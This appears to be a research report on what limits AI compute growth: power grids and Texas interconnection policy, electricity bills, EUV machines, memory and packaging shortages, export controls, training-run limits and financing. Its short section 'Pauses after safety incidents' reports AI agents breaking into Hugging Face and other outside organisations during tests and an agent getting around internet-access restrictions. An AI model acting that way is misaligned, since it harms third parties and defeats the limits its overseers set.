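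The order set no end date. It may not apply to sites outside ERCOT's region or to sites that generate all their own power, according to *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026). This gives developers another reason to build gas plants. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to curb growth. Lawyers were still concerned about the order on 9 November, when *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) opened with it.

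Opposition extends well beyond Texas. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Arshad reports that voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Places that hold such votes are likely to have organised opponents already, so the result overstates national opposition. But in a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

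### Household bills

Many opponents of data centres fear higher electricity bills. Arshad describes a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% to the bill if suppliers passed it on in full. Across four grids, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth, leaving other customers to cover the rest.

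The IEA's *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) compares US states, EU countries and parts of Asia between 2019 and 2024, and finds that electricity prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for existing plants and lines, which can lower everyone's price. Prices can rise where capacity is short, because the grid needs new equipment.

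These findings are compatible because Kauf's figures end before the growth of 2025 and average over whole states and countries, while the Cornell estimates include places with many data centres. Slow connections for new power plants also raise costs. The cost of securing enough capacity for PJM's customers rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in its 2025 auction. Works in Progress reports that the 2025 cost would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects waiting to be connected had been connected.

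Regulators can decide who pays for data centres' electrical infrastructure. Earlier in the summer of 2026, Abbott told the Texas commission to make data centres pay for their own. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power. This requirement may spare households part of the cost, but it sends more developers to the turbine manufacturers, whose order books are already full.

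## Making the chips

An AI chip passes through several factories before it reaches a data centre. A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, builds the processor on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Memory companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the processor with data. A packaging plant joins the two, and a server company installs the finished chip in a server. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

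### From wafer to server

The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. After developing the film, the foundry etches the pattern into the material underneath and adds new layers of conductors and insulators. It repeats this cycle dozens of times. The most advanced factories make "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" chips, though these names no longer match the size of any part of the chip.

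Each wafer holds many dies, the rectangles that become processors. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies pass testing at this stage, and that testing and cutting take one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and more tests take about eight more weeks. The usual packaging method, TSMC's CoWoS, puts the processor dies and several stacks of memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. If this step fails, the plant has to discard good processors and memory along with the package.

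| Step | Who can do it | Time to add capacity | Short now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the finest lithography machines | ASML | over a year from order to delivery | yes, until at least 2028 |
| Printing and etching advanced processors | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | years for a new factory | probably, since 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | years for a new factory, less to convert existing lines | yes, severely |
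| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | eased during 2025 |
| Testing and server assembly | many companies, including Dell and Supermicro for servers | less than for a chip factory | rarely named as a limit |

### The machines that print the circuits

Most lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine produces this light by firing lasers at molten tin, and a speck of dust can disrupt the process. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

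ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring yearly output to about 85 and then 110. By October these increases were no longer enough, and Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* reports that ASML will be unable to meet all its orders in 2027 or 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028.

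Jacobs explains in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that each machine takes months to assemble from parts made by a large network of suppliers, and that one missing part can stop the work. The suppliers need their own specialised equipment and trained staff, so ASML can't expand much faster than they can. ASML's chief executive says that the suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not currently the limit. The planned increases come from better use of existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a call with investors. The first phase of a new ASML campus should open in 2029.

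Plans for EUV output have been wrong before. In 2022 ASML planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. Weak orders may explain part of the shortfall, since ASML warned of a possible slowdown before AI demand took off.

TSMC said in July 2026 that it did not expect a lack of equipment to constrain its expansion. TSMC and ASML could both be right if TSMC, as ASML's largest customer, gets its machines on time while other chipmakers wait. ASML also sells upgrades that let some machines chipmakers already own process more wafers per hour.

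### From machines to gigawatts

In a podcast interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated what it takes to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI computing. Kandek (2026) gives his figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell: about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Together these need about 2 million EUV passes, each of which prints one layer on one wafer. That would occupy 3.5 EUV machines for a year.

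Dividing by 3.5 gives the yearly output that one machine supports. The chip count below assumes each chip needs 2.9 kilowatts of site power, the figure for a GB200 at peak load. Rubin chips probably need more, which would lower the chip count but not the gigawatts.

| Yearly quantity | One EUV machine | 65 machines, ASML's 2026 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes | 571,000 | 37 million |
| Processor wafers | 17,400 | 1.1 million |
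| Memory wafers | 48,600 | 3.2 million |
| AI chips | 98,000 | 6.3 million |
| Site power for those chips | 0.29 gigawatts | 19 gigawatts |

EUV machines keep working for years, so each year's deliveries add to the total. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another summary of the interview, estimates that about 700 will be in use by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. That is ten times the 20 gigawatts of AI servers the IEA expects the industry to add each year by then. But reaching 200 gigawatts would require every EUV machine in the world, leaving none to make chips for phones, cars or ordinary computers.

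The estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt could be too high. Two million passes on 3.5 machines means 65 wafers an hour per machine, day and night. Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, considers a machine that processes 174 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. At that rate, 1.6 machines would be enough. However, Chen infers from the size of SK Hynix's latest order that real output is well below 100 wafers an hour, which supports Patel's figure.

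Patel's figure of 61,000 processor wafers per gigawatt seems too high. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, and that processor wafers were 13% of spending on AI chip components in 2025. At $17,500 per wafer, this implies about 20 chips per wafer, so a gigawatt of GB200s, or about 341,000 chips, would need about 17,000 wafers. Patel may be including the ordinary processors and network chips in each server, but they would have to use more than twice as many wafers as the AI chips to make up the difference. With 17,000 processor wafers and the same amount of memory, a gigawatt would take about two EUV machines.

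On either estimate, EUV machines cost little compared with the computing they make possible. At $200 million each, 3.5 machines cost $700 million, while Patel estimates that renting one gigawatt of computing costs roughly $10 billion a year. AI companies could therefore afford to pay far more for the machines, but that would not shorten the months of assembly or open the new campus sooner.

### Memory replaces packaging as the main shortage

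In late 2024, packaging was the most constrained step in making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of that year and 99% in the following quarter. TSMC then expanded its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 within a year, and the four companies' share fell to 84%.

Memory became scarcer over the same period. The four companies used about two thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the H100 has 80. HBM made up 60% of spending on AI chip components in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put memory's share at nearly two thirds in May 2026.

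Memory companies can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to a discussion on the industry forum SemiWiki. Each gigabyte of HBM from a converted line replaces three to four gigabytes of ordinary memory, so the shortage has spread to memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive expects it to continue through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

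Memory companies are expanding. Memory accounted for 51% of ASML's sales of new systems in early 2026, and 45% of its machines went to South Korea, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand*. The memory companies still have to finish the factories that will house the machines.

### Why manufacturers hesitate

A chip factory takes years to build, and its owner needs many more years of sales to recover the cost. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a memory factory costs $20 billion, takes three years to build, and earns $5 billion a year during a price boom and $1 billion a year afterwards. If the boom lasts eight years from the start of construction, the factory repays its cost in its fourth year of operation. If the boom lasts only five years, the factory earns $10 billion in two good years and needs another ten years to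 recover the rest.

AI companies would gain from extra factories even if demand later fell, because chips would become cheaper. The manufacturers would bear the losses, so they have good reason to build fewer factories than AI companies want, unless their customers share the risk.

Some customers now sign contracts lasting several years. Nvidia has secured memory and processors this way, Kandek reports. ASML asks for down payments that its finance chief calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is also delaying accepting orders for 2029 and 2030 while it checks whether customers will be ready for its machines. Investors also have doubts about how long the boom will last. Chip stocks fell in October 2026 after Broadcom's chief executive compared investor sentiment in the industry to a casino.

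### Growth in supply, and how researchers estimate it

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July.

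Production of Google's chips, called TPUs, is growing faster. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and arranges their production, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful. For comparison, the world's AI chips totalled just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

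Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell, so researchers work backwards from revenue:

> chips sold = revenue from AI hardware × share from one chip model ÷ average price

For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the revenue from financial reports, the shares mostly from what executives tell investors, and the prices from analysts and the press. Nvidia has disclosed two totals that provide a check. In October 2025, it said it had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, while the method gives 4.3 million. For Blackwell chips, the method gives 2.54 million, about 15% below Nvidia's figure of 3 million.

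TPU estimates need more assumptions. For one quarter of 2026, Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking and attributed 85% of the remaining $6.42 billion, or about $5.5 billion, to Google. It then estimated a price per TPU from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. This method gave an estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000.

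The third-quarter jump is at least consistent with Broadcom's later results. Its AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the following fiscal quarter, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the quarter after that, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. But revenue alone can't show whether Google bought more chips or paid more for each one.

### More wafers, better chips and fewer phones

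Supply can grow because factories make more wafers, because each wafer provides more computing power, or because AI takes wafers from other products. Epoch AI estimates that over 2024–2025, world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose from about 2.5 million to 3.8 million, and the share used by the four AI chip designers rose from 7.1% to about 10%. Together, these increases roughly doubled the designers' wafer supply. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold, better chips account for roughly the rest.

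| Source of growth, 2024–2025 | Yearly factor | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced wafers | 1.53 | factories and EUV machines |
| Larger share of wafers for AI | 1.41 | AI's share cannot exceed 100% |
| More computing power per wafer | 1.16 | chip design and manufacturing methods |
| **Total** | **2.5** | |

The last factor is a remainder, so it includes any error in the others. But it is plausible, because much of a new chip's advantage comes from using more silicon. For example, the B200 joins two large dies, while the H100 has one.

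If AI's share of wafers had stayed the same, its capacity would have grown about 1.8-fold. The share can keep rising for some time, since Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together. At the same pace, however, AI would be using every advanced wafer within seven years. AI already takes almost all HBM, so diverting supply from other customers can add very little. Memory companies can still convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but that source of growth is also temporary.

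This already affects phone buyers. Kandek reports that high-end phones are becoming more expensive, that manufacturers are dropping some cheaper models, and that Xiaomi is halving production.

Growth in wafer output may slow too. About 300 EUV lithography machines were in use in early 2026. ASML's plans would raise that number by a little under 25% a year until 2028, less than half the rate at which advanced wafer output grew in 2025. If wafer output grew 25% a year, computing power per wafer grew 16% a year, and AI's share of wafers stopped rising, AI computing capacity would grow only about 45% a year. Faster machines or a large improvement in chip design would raise this figure.

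### Taiwan, Korea and export controls

The most advanced processors come mainly from Taiwan, and two of the three large HBM suppliers are South Korean. A war, blockade or major earthquake in either place could stop most production of AI chips within weeks. Data centres could keep using the chips they have, but growth would stop until other countries built replacement factories, which would still need ASML's machines.

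This concentration also gives governments control over who can buy the technology. Under pressure from the United States, the Netherlands was refusing ASML licences to export EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers in 2023, according to VietNamNet's *ASML đảm bảo cung ứng thiết bị đúc chip*. That year the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC still produced a 7-nanometre phone chip. Chipmakers can reach this level, and even 5 nanometres, by exposing each layer several times with DUV machines. But this is very expensive because it can take up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

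The United States has also restricted exports of finished chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rules, but the government banned them in October 2023. Nvidia then sold a much weaker chip, the H20, until the government blocked it in April 2025. The second ban left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000–700,000 H20s it could not sell. China-specific chips had made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal.

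Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone exported around 7 million stacks to them that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this was enough for about 1.75 million chips. The stockpile delayed the effect of the controls, but China will need its own HBM industry once it runs out. The loss of Chinese demand also left more HBM for American companies.

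Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Export controls probably explain only part of the gap between the two countries, since American companies also spend more on AI. But China has plenty of electricity, so a lack of advanced chips is more likely than a lack of power to limit its computing.

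### The electricity that chip factories use

Chip factories need reliable power too. An EUV machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, according to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, equivalent to a constant 1.16 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* reports a TechInsights forecast that all factories with EUV machines will together use more than 54 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, though the article misprints the figure as 54,000 gigawatts. The forecast is less than 6% of what the IEA expects data centres to use that year.

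The EUV machines would account for about 6.1 terawatt-hours of this, according to eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*, which makes the same error with units. The factories would therefore use about nine times as much electricity as their EUV machines. Patel estimates that the machines use 36 gigawatt-hours to make the chips for a one-gigawatt site. At that ratio, the factories as a whole would use roughly 320 gigawatt-hours, as much as the site would use in about two and a half weeks at an average of 75% of its capacity.

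The true figure may be higher, because memory wafers need fewer EUV passes than processors, so a larger share of their energy goes to other steps. The estimate also leaves out the energy for making silicon, chemicals and the factories themselves. Even three times the estimate would equal less than two months of the data centre's electricity use, and the chips typically last three to six years.

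## Which limit binds first

Power, chips and training data each limit how much compute a company can put into one training run, so they can be compared by the largest run each would allow. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated these maximums for 2030, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can use 10–40% of the available power or chips.

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
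|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays within each training step) | fixed by the hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to bind first and chips next, but thought power would be easier to expand because the energy industry is less concentrated than the chip industry. The study left open whether companies would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

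### Data and latency

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

> compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion, and Epoch AI put the indexed web at around 500 trillion. Images and video might add another 400 trillion. The range for data is so wide because estimates of how many text tokens one image is worth run from 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much video helps a model to reason.

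Models can also generate training data, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI guessed that a fully synthetic dataset would double the compute a model needs, and warned that models trained too heavily on such data might get worse. Reasoning models now learn partly from their own output, so a shortage of web text looks less serious than it did in 2024.

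Latency is a limit that more chips can't remove. During training, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the model's parameters before starting on the next batch. Each batch must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results along the way. Even with fast links inside one server, this takes at least 110 microseconds per layer. Extra chips can process a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size, adding data to the batch improves the model very little.

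Epoch AI calculates that the largest model that could be trained in nine months, with batches of 60 million tokens (the size reportedly used for GPT-4), would have 700 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP and 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each batch. Slower links between servers lower the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 35 times the compute of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible.

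### The power calculation

Meta's cluster of 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, at 1.7 kilowatts per chip, a little above more recent estimates. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large as Llama's, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

> 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Chips would become four times as energy-efficient, training with 8-bit numbers would halve the remaining energy use, and runs would last three times as long. Epoch AI rounded the result to 6 gigawatts. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

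| Assumption | In the study | Changed to | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.6 gigawatts |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4-fold | 5-fold | 22 gigawatts |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1 gigawatt |
| Length of the run | 216 days | 72 days, as for Llama | 17 gigawatts |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 11 gigawatts |
| Chips' gain in energy efficiency | 4-fold | 7.5-fold (40% a year) | 3 gigawatts |

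The growth of training compute matters most by far, because it compounds over six years. Run length comes next. Epoch AI and EPRI later forecast 4–16 gigawatts. Most of that range is above 5.6 gigawatts, partly because they expect runs to lengthen more slowly.

To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch AI assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

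### The forecast two years later

The estimate that the largest company would have about 10 gigawatts of power in 2030 now looks too cautious. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This is only a plan, but if OpenAI comes close to it, it will reach the 2030 figure years early. The largest single sites have also passed 1 gigawatt, the bottom of the range estimated for 2030.

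The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30–100% a year and each chip to become 44% faster, which together make 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth. Measured growth in new capacity since 2024 is about 2.5-fold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected 2.25-fold growth and a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 135 million by December 2027.

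Training runs are harder to check because companies rarely disclose their size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model known at the time. Fourfold yearly growth from 5 × 10²⁵ in mid-2024 predicts only about 2 × 10²⁶, so Grok 4 was ahead of the trend. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ takes another factor of 400:

- with fivefold yearly growth, in early 2029
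- with fourfold growth, in late 2029
- with 2.5-fold growth, in early 2032

Whether 2 × 10²⁹ arrives this decade therefore depends on whether training compute can keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

### How a few companies can outgrow the chip supply

So far, the leading companies have managed this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an estimated 20–30% at the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were already running. Epoch AI puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

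Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably had more compute than xAI. Epoch AI gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. These five together had roughly 40–50% of the operating total. Much of the rest was used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images and video, or run smaller companies' models.

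If a group of companies has a share s of the world's compute, and its compute grows g-fold a year while the world's grows w-fold, it reaches a share S after

> years = ln(S ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ w)

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI start at 25% in the table. The 60% column is a rough guess at how high that figure could rise while Google, Meta and others keep some chips for themselves.

| Companies' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to 60% | Years to 100% |
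|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.3 | 2.1 |

If the three companies grew at OpenAI's recent fourfold rate while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, their combined share of the world's compute would reach 60% at the end of 2027. They would probably have to slow down before it rose much further, because they would be taking each remaining chip from an owner with a good use for it. Some of their deals don't raise this share because they only move compute between the three. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

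A single training run can grow a little more than its company's total compute can, because final runs use only a small part of research compute. Once both have used up their room to grow, world capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year to keep the companies' compute growing fourfold a year, even as computing gets cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or 7–8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

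### The compute crunch

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could generate if it ran on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing speed.

A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole request at once, at a rate limited by its computing speed. Then it writes the answer token by token, fetching the model's parameters and its stored record of the request from memory each time, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculated how fast each stage could run, then corrected the results using 111 real tests, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical computing speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth.

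By this estimate, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long coding sessions. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI therefore inferred that a shortage was probably near.

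The comparison of growth rates doesn't establish this. Companies had enough capacity to process all the tokens counted, so if the count grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, they must have made up the difference in other ways, such as by using smaller models or idle chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models the tokens came from.

Total capacity also appears to exceed total demand. Providers processed about 5 billion tokens a second in requests and responses. If each request had 8,000 tokens and each response 1,000, models generated about 0.56 billion tokens a second, or one thirty-sixth of the estimated capacity. Tenfold growth in demand would take 3.3 years to close the gap, or 2.4 years if all requests were 128,000 tokens long. These times are overestimates because many of the chips are busy training models, leading models are probably larger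 than Kimi K2.6, and demand peaks during working hours.

Prices are better evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones replace them. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers were complaining about usage limits and blocked tools. A shortage had therefore begun by the spring, whatever the token counts imply about the future.

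Coding agents could prolong it. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as some Apple engineers are allowed to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* later estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on leading models. That is about one to six agents for each of the world's 30 million software engineers, leaving no memory for anyone else.

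### Whether the money lasts

The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion of capital in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing capital spending faster than their earnings.

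AI developers' own bills are growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, enough to cover spending at that rate, though it has other costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. That is less than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so it still needs investors to pay for its growth.

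Lenders have been willing to provide large sums for AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plan. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth, because the protected lenders also get their money back first. Still, some investors lent without that promise. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, which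 at the price of the first deal would cost up to $690 billion.

This is good evidence that money was not the immediate limit in 2026. It is weaker evidence about a downturn, because the case study covers one very successful company during a boom. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom could owe lenders up to $29 billion under its guarantee just as its own chip sales fell. Other suppliers might then stop offering such guarantees, and lenders would charge more or withdraw.

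Lower spending would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year, each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and nobody retires old chips. If spending then stayed flat, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If spending instead halved at once, first-year growth would be 1.4-fold. Fewer orders would also discourage manufacturers from building factories, so a brief fall in revenue could cause a chip shortage several years later.

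### Pauses after safety incidents

Security incidents, rather than limits on supply, caused some slowdowns in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations during tests. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause when an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

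The chips remained in place during these pauses, and the companies could use many of them for other work. But a researcher who later finds a gap in the record of large training runs could easily mistake it for a sign of a compute shortage.

### Power, chips or money

Chips will probably be the tightest limit worldwide until at least 2028, although power is the tightest at many American sites. In 2026, chip rents rose, AI companies used nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and ASML could not promise enough machines for 2027 or 2028. If money were the tightest limit, rents would have fallen and manufacturers would have had unsold chips. If power were the tightest limit worldwide, finished chips would be piling up, but Epoch AI reports that the time between delivery and use at the cloud company CoreWeave fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. This is weak evidence, since CoreWeave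 may order chips only for sites that already have power, but it is consistent with the other evidence. ASML, TSMC and three memory companies control how quickly the chip shortage eases.

Power could become the tighter limit sooner if chip production kept growing at its recent pace. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the roughly 13 million sold in 2025 need about 15 gigawatts. If the power needed for each year's chips keeps growing about 1.8-fold a year, it will reach 26 gigawatts for 2026, 47 for 2027 and 85 for 2028. The 2028 figure is more than the leading turbine makers can now produce in a year for all their customers. Spare grid capacity, solar power and batteries would help, but utilities, grid operators and local voters decide how quickly companies can use them.

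Chip production may well slow first. ASML's planned output suggests that AI computing capacity would grow by only 45% a year once AI's share of wafers stops rising. At that rate, better energy efficiency would offset nearly all of the growth, and each year's new chips would need a little under 30 gigawatts. Power would then be much less likely to become the main limit.

Money is most likely to bind from about 2028, when the leading AI companies can no longer grow by taking chips from others and have to pay for a larger total supply. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These five companies and their lenders will therefore largely decide how much more to buy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer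 of 2030 would cost $200 billion. Investors will pay for machines on that scale only if they expect AI to do a great deal of work that people now do.

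## Energy surplus and the thresholds machines would have to cross

Producing energy uses energy, for example to drill wells, refine fuel and build power plants. The energy left for other uses, such as heating homes and running data centres, is called the energy surplus, or net energy. Machines that took over human work would have to run on this surplus.

### Energy return on investment

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build and run it. The gas that a power plant burns doesn't count as an investment, but the energy used to extract, process and transport it does. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, derive the surplus from this ratio:

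> surplus = energy delivered − energy invested
>
> surplus fraction = surplus ÷ energy delivered = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Surplus fraction | Energy delivered per 100 units of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 |

An energy system uses 1/EROI of the energy it produces to run itself, so halving the EROI doubles that share. This takes little from the surplus when the share is 5%, but all of it when the share is 50%. A fall in EROI from 20 to 5 reduces the surplus from 95% to 80% of output, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it from 80% to 50%. Researchers call the steep part of this curve the net energy cliff.

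### Estimates for gas, nuclear, wind and solar power

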